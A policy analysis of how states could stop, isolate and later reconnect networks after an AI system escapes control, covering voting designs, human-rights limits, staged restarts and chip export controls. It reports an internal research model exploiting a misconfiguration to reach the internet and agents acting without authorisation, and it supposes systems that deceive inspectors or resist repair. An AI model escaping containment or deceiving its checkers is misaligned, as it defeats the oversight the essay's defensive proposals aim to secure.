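Few AI laws say who may stop a system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. Just three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to resume.

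A study by Perez suggests that giving somebody the power to stop an escaped AI agent will achieve little unless engineers have also built a way to do it. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI. In 632 of them, a stop would have been possible but the means or the authority was missing. Legal authority was the missing element in 506, or 80 per cent, but most of these incidents involved things like deepfakes and biased software. Among the 35 that involved agents acting with little supervision, authority was missing in only five, and the technical means in the other 30. The sample of agents is small, half of the cases where the technical means were missing involved vehicles, and the models often disagreed about how autonomous a system was.

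People who have the authority to stop a system may not use it. In February 2026 a man caught his clothing in an escalator at a station near Boston. Anyone there could have pressed the stop button, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without doing so, and he later died. Perez uses the case to illustrate one way a stop can fail. The opposite failure occurs when somebody triggers a stop without good reason.

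### Few deciders or many

Requiring more parties to agree makes isolation less likely, whether or not it is justified. Suppose five states vote independently on each alarm, and each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to isolate in a real failure and a 10 per cent chance in a false alarm. These numbers are invented.

| Votes needed out of five | Chance of a cut in a true failure | Chance of a cut in a false alarm |
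|---|---|---|
| One | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Five | 33% | 0.001% |

A simple majority does far better than either extreme, and it still works when a host denies the failure. If one of the five always votes against a cut, the chance of a cut in a true failure falls from 94 to 82 per cent under majority voting. If all five must agree, the chance falls to zero.

Some proposals would come close to the one-vote rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a version in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. A halt would be very fast, but one mistaken or malicious government could stop everyone. Finke assumes states do not have this ability and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

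Real votes would not be independent, since governments share intelligence and follow their allies. They also would not always be honest. A state could vote to isolate a rival to hurt the rival's companies or to get an excuse to cut off its own critics, though majority voting would at least require other states to vote with it.

On 12 June 2026, the American government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. According to Perez, the government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Foreign governments had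 no part in the decision, although their citizens and companies lost the service for nearly three weeks.

A network cut would hurt countries without frontier AI much more. They would lose payments, remote work and foreign cloud services because of a system they had not built. Article 50 of the Charter gives a state that suffers economically from Security Council measures a right to consult the Council, but no right to compensation. A neighbour that stops transit traffic under Article 35 of the ITU constitution does not breach that constitution, so the affected country may have no basis for a claim. These gaps are a strong argument for the compensation fund in the reconstructed protocol.

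An isolation order would need more than money to be legitimate. In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, Komaitis (2026) argues that developing countries should be equal participants in AI governance and that the great powers too often treat them as territory to compete over. This argument about AI governance in general is at least as strong for isolation. A government that had no say in the rules has less reason to obey an order that disconnects its hospitals, and its refusal could leave the AI system a route around the isolation.

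### Human rights limits

Human rights law also restricts what a government may do to its own people's connections. A 2022 report by the United Nations human rights office assesses internet shutdowns by whether they are lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

In an AI emergency, legality requires a clear, public law that already specifies who can order a cut and on what grounds. Necessity means that no less harmful measure would work, so a government may not disconnect a city if shutting down one data centre would be enough. Proportionality means that the cut must prevent more harm than it causes, and must end when it no longer does. Non-discrimination rules out a cut that covers only a minority's region or the opposition's websites.

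In a report on disinformation quoted by the Carter Center, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression took a harder line, calling internet shutdowns "an inherently disproportionate response" because they block so many other uses. This is convincing for false rumours, which a government can answer in other ways, but less so for a program that spreads through the network itself. But Iran's government described its June 2025 shutdown as a defence against cyberattacks, so calling a shutdown technical should not be enough to exempt it from the test.

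Courts are the usual safeguard. The UN's human rights chief wants a court to authorise any internet shutdown, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Says Any Internet Shutdown Should be Authorized by Court*. Court authorisation could take too long in the first hours of a large failure, unless a judge is on call and has already approved the plan in outline.

### The case for fast authority

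People who want automatic or delegated powers can also appeal to human rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that governments have a duty to protect people from catastrophic harm by AI, and that failing to do so may sometimes violate international law. On this view, a government that waits for a perfect procedure while a system spreads is also infringing rights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, argues that it may be crucial for authorities to be able to shut down dangerous systems quickly.

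Speed can also make a response more proportionate, because an official who can isolate one building in the first hour may never need to disconnect a country on the third day. Delegation can still be democratic if legislatures approve the rules in advance, each order expires quickly and a court reviews it afterwards.

This is a good argument for narrow cuts, but a much weaker one for an automatic cut between countries, because the false alarms would harm people who never agreed to the risk. Delegated powers also tend to outlast the reason for them, as Russia's mobile shutdowns have. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement includes monitoring that governments could abuse, but they argue that unrestricted development is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That may justify a limit on training, but it does little to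 settle who should be able to disconnect a country.

### Four ways to assign the decision

Each of four possible designs deals differently with a host that denies the failure.

| Design | Who decides | Likely speed | If the host denies the failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Days, perhaps hours | A permanent member can block the order | No action against the states with the most AI |
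| Standing expert body | A majority of appointed specialists | Hours | The experts can still confirm the failure | States may ignore or refuse to join it |
| US-China agreement | Both governments | Hours, if they trust the evidence | Either can block an order | Other countries have no vote |
| National decision with a duty to notify | Each state, for its own networks | Minutes to hours | Others can still cut their own links | Patchy cuts and easy misuse |

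The Security Council is the only body whose orders would bind nearly every state, but it would be of little use if the system were in China or the United States, since either could veto an order. It would be more useful against a smaller country that refused to act, or for extending isolation that others had already begun.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the important AI companies and computers. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two governments initially form an executive council, and both must agree to every new decision. Other members may join the council's discussions if invited, but cannot vote. The two governments can act quickly when both see the danger. If the failure begins in one of their countries, however, the other has to persuade that country's government to agree, even though it has the most to lose by admitting the failure.

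A standing expert body avoids the veto, but governments may not accept its authority. Finke considers an expert council for a different task, deciding when to relax limits on AI, and expects states to object if they disagree with the council about the risks. For isolation, a narrower role might solve this problem. The experts could report only whether the operator has lost control and whether copies of the system have crossed a border, and each government could judge how much disruption to accept.

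Letting each state decide on isolation, with a duty to notify, looks like the best starting point because states already have this right under Article 35. They would need to add a duty to give evidence with the notice and a limit on how long the isolation can last. The reconstructed protocol could then let each government order the two narrower levels, which affect developers and data centres in its own territory, without waiting for anyone else.

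Cutting traffic between countries, the widest level of isolation, should require a majority of the expert body to confirm the failure within its 24-hour deadline. Some of the experts should come from countries without frontier AI. A state could still suspend its own service without this confirmation, but other members would have no duty to follow and the fund would not pay for the damage.

In the hypothetical case, this would let the rest of the world disconnect from the host within a day and give the host's government independent findings to respond to. It would not switch off the machines. In nearly every circumstance, only the host can lawfully do that, so the other states would have to keep a communication channel open to its officials while the networks are disconnected.

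## Reconnecting networks after isolation

When Egypt ended its shutdown in 2011, most of its routes came back in under half an hour. Networks can be reconnected that quickly, but deciding that it is safe takes much longer, because officials need evidence that no dangerous system is left, whereas they needed only evidence of one to start the isolation. The parties at both ends of a link must also agree to restore it, even though a state can cut it alone.

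Emergency plans have paid little attention to reconnection. Somani and colleagues group their recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, with no heading for reconnection. In the first days, a disconnection that costs billions of dollars a day puts governments under pressure to reconnect too early. If it lasts for years, they may lose interest in reconnecting at all.

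### Removing the threat first

Gruetzemacher puts a separate step, threat neutralisation, between containment and recovery, so that the threat is eliminated before containment is relaxed. A contained system can do little harm, but it may still be running, and copies may remain on machines that nobody has checked. Lifting the restrictions too soon "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". The situation could even be worse than before, because the system may have learned from its failed attempt and states may be reluctant to bear the cost of disconnecting networks again.

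Removing the threat can be much easier after a cascade than with an adversarial system, which may deceive the people checking for it. Gruetzemacher expects the line between easy and hard cases to be unclear in practice.

The only sure way to keep the threat from spreading again is to leave some connections cut indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment would come close, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was close to existential. So when states reconnect, there will nearly always be some chance that the threat remains.

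Officials can restore some services before they reconnect networks. Recovery can begin once the AI system is contained, although recovery is harder while the system survives. For example, if officials stopped a system by cutting its electricity, they could disconnect its networks and then turn the power back on.

### What a clean search proves

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence, but its strength depends on what the search would have found. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a copy remains, and that a search would find it 90 per cent of the time. After a clean search, the chance that a copy remains is

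(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = about 9 per cent

A second clean search reduces the chance that copies remain from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent, if its errors are independent of the first search's. But if the first search misses copies because a tenth of the relevant machines are not on anyone's list, later searches will miss the same machines and the chance will stay at 9 per cent. In that case, a better inventory would help more than another search.

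Inspectors can test the 90 per cent figure by planting harmless files on some machines and counting how many the searchers find. The test only measures how well they search machines the inspectors know about.

A period without incidents is also evidence of safety, but only limited evidence. After 30 days without an incident, officials can be 95 per cent confident only that incidents happen less than about once every ten days on average. This assumes a steady rate, but a system that stays inactive until the networks are reconnected would cause no incidents before then.

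Any waiting period before reconnecting networks would be a judgement about how much risk to accept, because a copy of an AI system can sit unused on a disk for years. Software has no incubation period on which to base the wait, as diseases do. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last known case, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. Even that rule is imperfect, since the WHO declared Liberia free of the disease in May 2015 and new cases appeared the following month.

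### Five stages of reconnection

No government has published a procedure for reconnecting a country after an AI failure, so the one below is a reconstruction. The idea of a restricted restart comes from Gruetzemacher, who suggests that systems return in a "safe mode" for diagnostics and that AI data centres could have a version of this mode designed for loss of control.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed | Who certifies it |
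|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Operators list and search every machine that could hold a copy | The list agrees with chip registers and power records; searchers find the planted files | The national regulator |
| Restricted restart | Machines start from trusted software, with no outside links | Files match clean originals; power use fits the declared work | The regulator and foreign inspectors |
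| Limited links | Listed services exchange traffic through monitored gateways | Test messages and traffic logs match the list in both directions | A majority of the expert body |
| Observation | Operators raise capacity in steps and bring AI services back last | No unexplained activity for a period set in advance | A majority of the expert body |
| Full links | Normal routes return and monitoring continues | Operators have shown that they can cut the links again on time | The governments at both ends |

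The inventory would probably take the longest. By late October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, even though those incidents did not require isolation. For the restricted restart, staff need search tools and clean software on site before disconnecting, or they will have trouble getting fixes, as organisations that disconnected during the Morris worm did.

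The people who certify a data centre for reconnection should not stand to gain from the decision. Its owner loses money every day it stays closed, while a rival country's companies may gain customers. NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023), the US nuclear regulator's procedure for plants with serious problems, divides this responsibility. A regional official approves the restart, but two senior officials at headquarters must agree. An oversight panel normally needs at least one headquarters member present to make decisions. A similar rule for reconnection would require at least one expert from outside the host country to take part in approving each stage.

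*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's own training runs. Before a run starts or continues, a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The dissenting report would be worth copying in a treaty, but not the veto, which would let one hostile government keep another country offline for as long as it liked.

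### How exchanges, grids and reactors restart

If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes and then resume with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. This happened on 9 March 2020, minutes after the market opened. Nobody had to establish why prices had fallen before trading resumed, because the remedy was the pause itself, which gave traders time to think, and another halt would have done little harm. A timed restart might also suit some cascades between AI systems.

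Power engineers restart a failed grid in small sections. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, engineers used plants that can start without an outside supply, and electricity from France and Morocco. They added customers gradually so that supply kept pace with demand, and joined two live sections only after matching their frequencies. Spain's transmission grid was working again about 16 hours after the collapse, months before investigators could fully explain the cause. Reconnecting AI networks in small sections would also help, since a renewed failure in one need not bring down the others. But an AI system, unlike a grid, might hide its faults from engineers or resist repair.

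Nuclear regulators are stricter about causes, partly because of a restart that went wrong. On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically because both of its trip breakers stayed closed. The operators shut it down by hand without realising that the automatic system had failed. The reactor went back into operation, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. BEco, which ran the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, later described the first failure as "unrecognized" in its own restart procedure.

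Improper maintenance had worn out the relays that open the breakers, according to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*. The NRC then required every plant to analyse unplanned shutdowns, record enough data to diagnose them before restarting, and test safety equipment after maintenance before returning it to service.

An isolation protocol needs all of these. Operators should save logs before they wipe any machines, or nobody will be able to tell how the system escaped. They should also test the means of disconnection before restoring the links, so the last stage in the table depends on this test.

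Restart criteria also have to exist before anyone needs them. GAO's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable--But Criteria Needed* (1989) examined the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the regulator had closed in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. As the title suggests, GAO accepted the regulator's actions but criticised the lack of set criteria. Today a panel writes a checklist for each restart, with a justification for every item, and closer oversight continues after the restart until the plant has performed acceptably. If states wrote the criteria during an AI emergency, each would already know whether it wanted to reconnect and could push for criteria that suited it.

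OpenAI's restarts in 2026 are the closest AI example. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. Safety and alignment work had priority for the move to new environments. In mid-August a significant number of workloads were still paused, and the company was holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment.

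The staged restart was sensible, but in September an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Three weeks later, according to KSL, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

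OpenAI owned the machines and could stop them at any time, yet it missed at least one way out. A country would have to check equipment belonging to thousands of organisations. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues, and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Officials reconnecting a country should therefore expect to miss something and keep the ability to disconnect it again.

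### How a temporary cut could last

The pressure to reconnect is strongest at the start and may fade. Let B be the value of a restored link to a state, q the chance of a renewed failure, H the harm that failure would do, and K the cost of restoring the link. The state should reconnect if

B > qH + K

Suppose that soon after the cut, B is 100, qH is 40 and K is 10, in arbitrary units. The state should reconnect, because B is greater than the sum of qH and K, which is 50. Three years later, B has fallen to 60 and K has risen to 30, while qH is still 40. The sum of qH and K is now 70, which is more than B, so the state should leave the link closed even though the danger hasn't changed.

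If B and K change at a steady rate, the advantage of reconnecting shrinks by 20 a year and disappears after two and a half years. Another year of searching is therefore worth the delay only if it reduces qH by more than 20, even before counting the benefits lost that year. If three years of searching had halved qH to 20, the state should still reconnect, because 60 is more than 50.

B falls mainly because people find substitutes. A company that loses its foreign cloud provider moves to a domestic one, and once it has paid for the move, the foreign service is valuable to it only for what it does better than the domestic one.

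Networks become harder to reconnect as their standards diverge. Separated networks miss each other's security updates, and many of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity expire within 90 days. Engineers can fix these problems in weeks. After a few years, however, the two sides may have different software, equipment and data laws, which take far longer to reconcile.

Domestic firms that grew while foreign competitors were absent will lobby against the competitors' return, and a government may have to compensate these firms or accept their opposition. Lost trust also raises K, because each side wants more inspections, and it can raise a government's estimate of q even if q itself is the same. Some states will also have commercial and security reasons for separation that are unrelated to the failure.

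### Links that reopened and links that did not

Several long closures have ended despite such changes. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border as part of a blockade by four Arab states. Qatar flew in thousands of cows and became self-sufficient in fresh milk, which it had mostly imported. Saudi Arabia reopened the border in January 2021. The road was still there, and a dairy industry could not replace all the other trade and travel across the border.

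The Suez Canal was closed for eight years after the war of 1967. Shipowners had meanwhile ordered tankers too large to use it, which reduced the benefit of reopening it, and Egypt had to clear mines and wrecks before ships could return in 1975. Egypt then spent several more years enlarging the canal to win back some of the tankers. Reopening was expensive, but Egypt earned the tolls and so had good reason to pay for it.

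In July 2009, after riots in Xinjiang, China cut off the region's internet and blocked Facebook. The authorities restored Xinjiang's internet the following year but have never lifted the Facebook block. That block was much easier to keep because Chinese social networks could take Facebook's place, whereas Xinjiang had no substitute for a working internet. Substitutes may not fully explain the difference, however, because the government also wanted to control what people read.

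France belongs to Europe's passport-free Schengen area, but the temporary border checks it introduced in November 2015 were still in place ten years later. The government kept renewing them when they were due to expire. Russia's approved list for mobile internet has also outlasted its original purpose.

So substitutes alone do not keep a link closed. A closure seems more likely to last if the government that can end it also benefits from it, as with China's block on Facebook. This is a worry for AI and cloud services, because a government that blocks foreign ones could gain both control over information and a protected domestic industry.

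### Treaty terms against drift

Letting isolation orders expire by default is the obvious safeguard, but it conflicts with threat neutralisation. The reconstructed orders lapse after one to seven days unless members renew them, which could reconnect a country while copies remained. This is the reset that Gruetzemacher warns about. Discussing OpenAI's August pause, former board member Helen Toner similarly argued that a pause should give a lab enough time to meet a safety bar, instead of lasting for a fixed period, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom expected the length and strength of OpenAI's effort to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

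Toner is right about the danger, but under this rule a state that prefers to stay closed can always say that others have not met the standard. A treaty could combine the two approaches. When an order lapsed, the country would move to the next stage of reconnection rather than directly to full links. The expert body could renew an order only by a majority vote, and after 90 days only by a larger majority.

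Who renews a measure matters a great deal. The French government could extend its own border checks, but the US Congress had to vote to extend section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk. Congress passed the section in 2001, and it lapsed more than 18 years later, in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on renewing it. Even a measure that needs legislators' votes can last a long time if most of them are content to renew it.

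Members would also have to limit their use of Article 35 of the ITU constitution, which lets them suspend service indefinitely. They could promise that once the experts had certified the other side, they would end any suspension that began under the protocol. A state that broke the promise would lose its compensation from the fund.

Other terms could keep K low by requiring each state to maintain the closed links, keep the addresses and contracts ready, and, where safe, send test messages every month. If this upkeep had held K at 10 in the earlier example, reconnection after three years would have been worth 60 and cost 50.

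Protected firms are harder to deal with, but trade law has a useful model. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards lets a country restrict imports temporarily when a surge seriously harms a domestic industry. A restriction planned for more than a year must be loosened at regular intervals, and it normally cannot last more than eight years in total. An isolation treaty could set similar rules, with a much shorter limit, for any preference for domestic cloud or AI services that a state introduced during the cut. Firms would then know from the start that foreign competition would return.

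## Economic and technical pressures toward separate computing blocs

Governments and companies are already restricting who can buy chips, rent computing power and use AI models across borders, mostly for reasons unrelated to a large AI failure. The United States wants to keep its best chips from China, which is trying to end its dependence on them. European governments worry about relying on American cloud companies. These pressures have divided some layers of computing much more than others.

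### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until recently it allowed Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips to rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000.

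A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the gap. BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centres that already serve companies based in China on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

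"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) = about 758 chips

INF Tech's 2,300 chips, which are newer and faster, would exceed the threshold at least three times over. The rule counts linked data centres as one if they work together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading chips across several buildings. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

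The rule may leave a gap because it controls exports, and Tan noted in May that the bureau has few powers over data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company might still be able to rent chips there, where American intelligence agencies could observe it more easily. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House of Representatives by May, would cover American data centres too by treating remote use as an export.

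### The first effects

The rule could cut off a substantial part of China's computing power. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China rents 23 per cent of its total from abroad in 2026. About two-thirds of this rented computing is in Southeast Asia, which would make the region's share about 15 per cent of China's total.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI may have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Both claims come from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's is a worst-case forecast.

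Prices have moved in the direction one would expect if the market were splitting. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reports that the hourly price of renting a B300, Nvidia's top chip, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Asian data centres were looking for American buyers for capacity meant for Chinese customers. Meanwhile, a server with these chips cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. A lasting gap between prices inside and outside China would be good evidence that the market had split, but a 7 per cent fall in one month is weak evidence, especially since the rental price was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier.

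Malaysia has a lot to lose because it attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent.

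Even so, Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule, Stan reports. It also advised operators not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). It acted within a week, probably because its data centres can replace Chinese tenants more easily than they can replace Nvidia's chips.

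### China's own chips

*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling the Associated Press that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before the export controls. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those shares for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000.

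American controls explain only part of this change. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for licences to China with case-by-case review. By the time Nvidia had permission to sell the chip, however, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic ones. Even if the United States relaxed its controls further, the Chinese government might keep the markets apart.

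Chip counts overstate China's progress. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon perform about 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100. If all 572,000 chips Huawei shipped performed in that range, they would equal 143,000 to 257,000 H100s. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) likewise finds that Chinese chips have won over half the home market but that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

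The main bottleneck is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has limited capacity, and AI companies compete for it with phone and car makers. SMIC also cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, because the Dutch government does not let ASML, the only company that sells them, export them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

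Supporters of the controls think they will preserve the American lead, while opponents expect them to speed up China's effort to do without American chips. Both could be right over different periods. Tan warns that Washington can use cloud controls as leverage only once. Now that Washington has used them, it may slow Chinese developers for a few years but have less influence over them afterwards. The longer-term effect matters more for the formation of blocs, because a China with good chips of its own could also supply other countries.

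### Europe's reliance on American cloud companies

Europe imports more than 80 per cent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mostly from the United States, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026). European companies had about 29 per cent of the continent's cloud market in 2017, a figure cited by the European Commission and reported in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put their share at about 15 per cent by 2025.

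European leaders fear that this dependence could be "weaponized" by a foreign government (*EU's 10-billion-euro push for AI gigafactories aims to close tech gap*, 2026). The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, showed that this fear has some basis, although the order did not target Europe.

On 3 June the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, member states would have to assess the risk of foreign control before buying cloud services for critical public services, and would sort those services into four levels of sensitivity. The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance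 on foreign cloud* (2026).

None of this is binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. CISPE, a trade group of European cloud companies, worries that loopholes would let the large American providers stay, according to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*. The rules would mainly cover what public bodies buy, so a private company in Munich could keep renting cloud services from Amazon.

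The largest planned investment is in AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that about €10 billion would come from public funds and €20 billion from private investors, but backers had committed only about €1 billion at that point.

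Each European centre would hold at least 100,000 advanced chips, so seven would need at least 700,000, slightly more than Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026. Europe would control the buildings and the companies that run them, but the chips would still be American. An American export ban could therefore cut off new chips, although those already installed would keep working.

The EU's special envoy for industrial AI has suggested a larger goal for Europe of 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). How hard this would be depends on how fast everyone else builds. If, hypothetically, Europe had 5 per cent today and the world total doubled every year for four years, the total would be 16 times larger and Europe would need 48 times its present capacity to reach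 15 per cent. The seven gigafactories would only somewhat more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 public AI centres.

### Laws that keep data at home

Data localisation laws require companies to store certain data inside a country, and some also forbid sending the data abroad. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes these laws, counted 144 measures in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. The OECD, using a narrower definition, counted about 100 in 40 countries in early 2023, and more than two-thirds of these both required local storage and banned transfers. The current total is probably higher.

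Governments restrict where data can be stored or sent for different reasons. India's central bank requires payment companies to store data on Indian payments in the country so that it can supervise them. Russia and China want their authorities to have access to their citizens' data. The United States long argued against such restrictions, but in April 2025 it began restricting transfers of bulk sensitive data, such as genetic and location records, to China and several other countries. A year earlier, China had loosened its rules slightly by exempting many routine business transfers from security reviews.

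Localisation laws divide data by country rather than by bloc. An American cloud company can usually comply with a storage rule by building a data centre in the country, and many have done so. The data then stays in the country, but on foreign-owned servers with foreign chips. Such laws may even spread American infrastructure to countries that would otherwise have used a data centre elsewhere.

### Who may use a model

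Developers of closed models can refuse customers by region, and American developers increasingly do. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Governments also restrict which chatbots are available. China requires public chatbots to pass a security review, and the leading American ones are not officially available there. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and several governments barred it from official devices.

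A newer dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3. He also said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

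Safeguards against distillation seem to be having some effect. One of The Business Times' sources said they are part of the reason Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is late. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, Chinese developers can make up for part of what they lose by using their computing power more efficiently.

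Public purchasing rules could also divide AI models into blocs. The European proposal covers AI systems as well as cloud services, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, so a ministry might have to prefer a European model to a better American one. The proposal is not yet law, so it has had no measured effect.

### Cables and standards

American security agencies have discouraged new cables between the United States and China for years. In 2020 Google and Facebook gave up plans to land a Pacific cable in Hong Kong after the agencies objected. In August 2025 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that make it much harder for Chinese-controlled companies to get a licence for a cable to the United States. These measures have changed where companies build cables, but data still travels between the two countries on existing direct cables and can also travel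 through Japan or Singapore.

Separation has made even less progress in internet standards. Huawei and its partners proposed a replacement for the internet's basic protocol, called New IP, at the International Telecommunication Union in 2019. Western governments and many engineers opposed it, and it never became a standard. Even the countries that have imposed national internet shutdowns still use the same protocols as everyone else.

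Standards are more likely to diverge in the software that runs AI chips. Most AI developers rely on Nvidia's CUDA, which does not run on Huawei's chips. Huawei has an equivalent, CANN, but moving a program from one to the other takes work. Common tools such as PyTorch hide much of the difference, so this is mainly a problem for engineers who need the highest speed. Tan warns that Southeast Asian countries that turned away from American chips might also abandon American technical standards.

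### AI-assisted attacks as a reason to close networks

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents have risen sharply since September 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" on 24 November, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, many of which may involve AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose roughly eightfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns were targeting critical infrastructure around the world, Newsweek reported.

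These attacks strengthen the case for closing networks. If most attackers are abroad and each can now attack many more targets, a government may think it safer to block foreign traffic than to wait for every hospital and water company to improve its defences. A government that already wants more control over its network can also use the attacks to justify it.

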